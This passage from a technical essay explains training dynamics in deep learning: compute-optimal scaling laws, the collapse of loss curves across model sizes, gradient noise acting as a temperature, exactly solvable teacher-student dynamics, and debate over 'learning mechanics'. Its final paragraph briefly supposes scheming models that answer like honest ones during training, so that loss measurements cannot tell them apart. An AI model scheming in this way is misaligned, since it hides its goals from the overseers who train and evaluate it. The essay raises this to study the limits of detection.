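|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The smallest model is closest to convergence and has the highest loss. From Chinchilla's position, doubling the text would lower the loss by 0.017, and so would doubling the number of parameters. At the best split the two must be about equally worthwhile, which for a fixed product ND requires

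$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The third term is then always α/(α + β), or 49%, of the loss above E, so larger budgets do not bring training closer to convergence in relative terms. If developers follow the formula, a model a thousand times the size of Chinchilla will also stop with about half of its loss above E due to unfinished training.

Such a run also has no natural end point. A system that relaxes exponentially gets as close to equilibrium as anyone needs within a few relaxation times, but a power law has no such timescale. Removing nine-tenths of Chinchilla's last term would take about 540 times as much text, or some 760 trillion tokens. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for longer than the formula recommends, because it is cheaper to run, but even ten times as much text would leave 0.032 of the term's 0.075.

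These figures are rough. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, and with the original constants the last term would be 0.142. The original constants also imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against several kinds of disturbance and found the practical guidance robust. The formula may not be the best available, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes another whose errors are mostly smaller, including for models and datasets larger than those used in the fit.

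### Data and steps in a single pass

When a model reads its text only once, D measures both the amount of data and the length of training. The third term could therefore reflect too little data, which would raise the loss even of a network at equilibrium, or too little training time. Wurgaft's small transformers have the same ambiguity.

The learning rate helps to partly separate the effect of temperature from that of the amount of evidence. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model of the same size whose schedule ended at that number of tokens. Both models have seen the same amount of text, so the amount of evidence cannot explain the difference. Part of the loss depends on the current learning rate, as it would if the learning rate set a temperature.

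### One loss curve for models of different sizes

The regularity extends from the final loss to the whole course of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the pixels of small images or the moves in chess games. For a model with p parameters, let t* be the compute-optimal number of training tokens and L₀ the estimated loss that no model could remove. They rescaled each run's loss curve to

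$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(xt^*)-L_0}{L(t^*)-L_0}$$

where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The rescaled curves of all the models were nearly identical.

If the loss is a sum of two power laws, this follows from the balance that makes a run compute-optimal. In suitable units, let the loss be

$$L(t,p)=L_0+t^{-\mu}+p^{-\nu}$$

At the best split, the training term is always r = ν/μ times the size term. Substituting this into the definition of ℓ cancels the number of parameters and leaves

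$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

If the formula with Besiroglu's exponents also holds partway through a run, a model of any size would have 64% more removable loss a tenth of the way through training than at the end, and 14% more halfway through.

Qiu and colleagues measured the remaining differences by comparing the relative standard deviation of ℓ across sizes and seeds with the relative variation in a single model's removable loss across seeds. At a constant learning rate the two were about equal. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, they found what they named supercollapse, in which the rescaled curves agreed more closely than repeated runs of one model did, for up to the last half of training.

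The comparison is less remarkable because the rescaling divides each run's loss by its own final loss. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance at 80% of the way through usually still has a high loss at the end, so the division removes most of the chance variation. At x = 1 the curves agree by definition. Supercollapse therefore describes the shape of the curve, and forecasting a new run's final loss still requires a scaling law and is still subject to variation between seeds.

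The agreement is also fragile, which makes it useful for detecting mistakes. In the chess models, the compute-optimal number of tokens grew as p^1.02. With p^1.2 instead, the curves separated. If both exponents give the smallest model the same amount of text, p^1.2 gives a model eight times as large about 45% more than p^1.02 does. In simpler networks, the curves separated when all widths shared one learning rate instead of following μP, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. This happened even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly the same.

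Training time also has to grow with the model. Theories of infinitely wide networks usually hold training time fixed, and they predict that networks of different widths will follow the same trajectory at first. According to Qiu and colleagues, Vyas and colleagues showed in 2023 that the trajectories then gradually diverge as the effects of finite width accumulate.

Language models trained with realistic recipes can show the same collapse. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, reports it for the Celerity family, whose models were all trained with the same number of tokens per parameter. The Llama 2 curves do not collapse, because the models differ in tokens per parameter and in a timescale that depends on the learning rate and weight decay, much like 1/(ηλ) in the normalised image classifiers. The Cerebras researchers also used departures from the common curve to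 locate numerical faults in large runs.

### Fast directions near equilibrium, slow ones still descending

Lowering the learning rate bends the loss curve away from a sum of power laws, and Qiu and colleagues explain the bend with a model of gradient noise. Near the bottom of a quadratic bowl, the average loss is approximately

$$\bar L(\tau)\approx \mathcal F(\tau)+\tfrac14\,\eta(\tau)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma(\tau)$$

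Here τ is the sum of the learning rates used so far, F is the loss that training without noise would have reached, and Tr Σ is the total variance of the gradient noise. The first term depends on the whole training run so far, while the second depends only on current conditions, as does the energy of a gas that adjusts quickly to its surroundings.

To test the formula, they used the loss curve from a run with a constant learning rate to predict the curves for other schedules. They replaced the factor ¼ with an adjustable constant, and a single value, 0.21, worked well for all the schedules, model sizes and lengths of training. But they measured the noise during the run whose loss they were predicting, so the test is better evidence for the explanation than for the formula's ability to forecast. Forecasting may still be possible, because the ratio of noise to removable loss depended on training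 progress in nearly the same way at every model size, so it could be measured in a small run.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, describe the same split as a landscape in which a river flows along the floor of a steep valley. Their simplest version has one fast variable x, the position across the valley, and one slow variable y, the position along the river:

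$$\ell(x,y)=c(y)+\tfrac12 a(y)\,x^2$$

At a fixed learning rate, x soon reaches a steady distribution, while the river variable y keeps descending. If the noise acts as a temperature T, bouncing between the walls adds T/2 to the loss on average, whatever their steepness a. A long stage at a high learning rate moves the network down the river, and a final stage at a falling rate lets it settle to the valley floor. Many developers already used this schedule, and the model explains why the loss drops quickly at the end.

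The fast variable also pushes on the slow one. The average force along the river is

$$-c'(y)-\tfrac12a'(y)\,\langle x^2\rangle=-\frac{d}{dy}\Big[c(y)+\tfrac T2\ln a(y)\Big]$$

because ⟨x²⟩ equals T/a. The expression in brackets is the free energy of the fast variable at a given point on the river. A stretch of river where the walls become twice as steep in 1,000 fast directions raises this free energy by 347T, the figure that separated the two valleys in the first section. A hot network can therefore fail to enter a narrow gorge even when the river runs downhill into it.

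This picture includes a limited form of equilibrium. A pot of soup cooling on a table has a meaningful temperature even before it reaches equilibrium with the kitchen, because its molecules exchange energy much faster than the pot loses heat. Similarly, T and a are enough to calculate the loss from the fast directions, but predicting y requires its starting point and the elapsed time.

The picture's accuracy for a real model depends on whether the model's directions divide cleanly into fast and slow. A power law suggests that they don't, because a sum of many exponential decays follows a power law only if the decay rates cover a wide range. The picture also simplifies by giving the valley a single temperature, whereas steeper directions were hotter in the ImageNet classifier that Kunin and colleagues studied. Liu and colleagues compared their model with real language-model training, and their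 institute describes the agreement as qualitative and often quantitative.

### Equations of motion for a few aggregate quantities

A few quantities can follow a predictable course even when the system is far from equilibrium. The air is never in equilibrium, for example, but its pressure, temperature and wind speed follow equations that do not involve individual molecules. Theorists can derive equations of this kind exactly for some networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites a 1995 example by Saad and Solla, in which a student network with one hidden layer learns from a teacher of the same type.

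Suppose that the inputs **x** consist of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The student's hidden units have weight vectors **w**ᵢ and the teacher's have **v**ₙ. Each network adds up g(**w**ᵢ·**x**) or g(**v**ₙ·**x**) over its units, where g is a fixed nonlinear function. At every step the student sees a new example and makes the update

$$\mathbf w_i\leftarrow \mathbf w_i+\frac{\eta}{d}\,\delta_i\,\mathbf x,\qquad \delta_i=g'(\mathbf w_i\!\cdot\!\mathbf x)\,\big(\text{teacher's output}-\text{student's output}\big)$$

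Now consider only the overlaps between weight vectors,

$$R_{in}=\mathbf w_i\!\cdot\!\mathbf v_n,\qquad Q_{ij}=\mathbf w_i\!\cdot\!\mathbf w_j$$

A single step changes them by an amount of order 1/d. Over many steps the random parts largely cancel and the averages add up. With time t measured as the number of steps divided by d, the result for large d is

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i\,u_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ij}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i h_j+\delta_j h_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_j\rangle$$

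where hᵢ = **w**ᵢ·**x** and uₙ = **v**ₙ·**x**. The last term comes from the squared length of the update, because |**x**|² is close to d.

These equations are useful because they are closed, meaning that the averages on the right depend only on R and Q, given the fixed overlaps among the teacher's units. This holds because h and u are Gaussian, and all these overlaps are their variances and correlations. The student's error on new examples depends only on R and Q for the same reason. If each network has two hidden units, seven numbers describe the student's progress, whether it has 2,000 weights or 2 billion. Random deviations from the predicted course shrink as 1/√d, which is the concentration described in the first section, applied to a system that changes over time.

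In the simplest case, the calculation fits on one line. Let each network have a single unit, let g leave its input unchanged, give the teacher's weight vector length 1, and add noise of variance s² to the labels. The student's average error e, which is half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's noise-free output, then obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\eta(2-\eta)\,e+\tfrac12\eta^2s^2$$

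With η = 0.5 and s² = 0.1, a student that starts with all weights at zero has e = 0.5. At t = 3, which is 30,000 examples for a student with 10,000 inputs, e is 0.068, still four times its eventual floor of 0.017, so the prediction is accurate well before the student stops improving. The learning rate causes this floor, which for small η is ηs²/4, the same as the noise term in Qiu's formula.

The derivation depends on fresh examples. If the student sees an example twice, its weights contain a trace of that example by the second update, so an average over new inputs no longer describes that update. Dynamical mean-field theory, the modern form of the approach, handles this by tracking how a typical unit's activity at one time correlates with its activity at every earlier time. Huang and Deng describe it as a way to follow networks whose features change during training. Its equations remain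 closed, but solving them takes a lot of computation. With 100 examples and 1,000 steps, there are 100,000 combinations of example and step, and so about 10¹⁰ correlations between them, or half that after allowing for symmetry.

Language-model pretraining resembles the favourable case because its examples are mostly new. But text is not Gaussian, and no one knows of a small set of overlaps that would give closed equations for a language model. The collapse of the loss curves is indirect evidence that the loss behaves as if such a set existed.

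### Learning mechanics and its critics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argue that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. It would use coarse aggregate quantities to describe the course of training, and would aim for accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case guarantees. They point out that researchers already know a network's exact equations of motion and can record every weight, an advantage physicists seldom have with the systems they study. In their view the obstacle is complexity, which physicists have dealt with before by finding laws for aggregate quantities first and explaining them later, as with the gas laws.

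Many theorists assume that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and his co-authors call this working assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is true, finite size saves computation but usually worsens performance. They would consider it false if someone showed that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

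Simon and his co-authors acknowledge that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponents of a scaling law from the data and architecture in realistic settings, so developers measure them by training small models. The forecasts earlier in this section therefore do not come from the objective alone, although they do not require inspecting weights. Simon and his co-authors also warn that most macroscopic quantities follow no simple general law, or at least do not appear to until someone plots them against the right variable.

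Critics doubt that the predictable quantities are the ones that matter. The clearest practical success so far is a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and initial weights as models grow, and engineers could have found those by experiment or with toy models. Learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so researchers could not audit a network with it alone. Its advocates accept much of this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

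A small calculation supports the critics. Suppose an ability lowers a model's loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000. It then lowers the average loss by 0.0002. Among the 300-million-parameter models in the section on repeated runs, the standard deviation of the loss between seeds was about 0.008, 40 times as large, so even with a perfect theory of the loss we could not tell whether a given model has the ability.

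A theory of other aggregates might do better, and equations of motion suggest when. Suppose that a network can adopt strategy C or strategy D, and that whichever is ahead tends to crowd out the other. Let m be the lead of C over D, averaged over M units. Early in training, a simple equation for this is

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=k\,m+h$$

where k measures how strongly a lead reinforces itself and h measures how much the data, architecture and optimiser favour C. Random initial weights give m a starting value of around ±1/√M. The solution grows exponentially, and its sign depends on whether the starting value is above or below −h/k.

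If h is zero, the outcome is a coin toss at every size. A larger network starts with a smaller random lead, but the lead only needs a little longer to grow, by a time proportional to ln M. Concentration does not help, because the dynamics amplify the fluctuation that averaging had suppressed. If h/k is 0.01, the result is quite different:

| Units that average together | Probability that the network adopts C |
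|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The calculation ignores noise during training, and a real network would have many such choices that affect one another. Still, it suggests that a behaviour that varies between seeds in small models may become reliable in large ones if something in training favours it. This would fit Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that the larger Pythia models grew more alike late in training while the smallest did not. It also means that the critics' objection is strongest for near-ties. Schemers and honest models answer alike during training, so any preference between them would have to come from the architecture and the optimiser, and a scaling law for the loss does not measure that preference.
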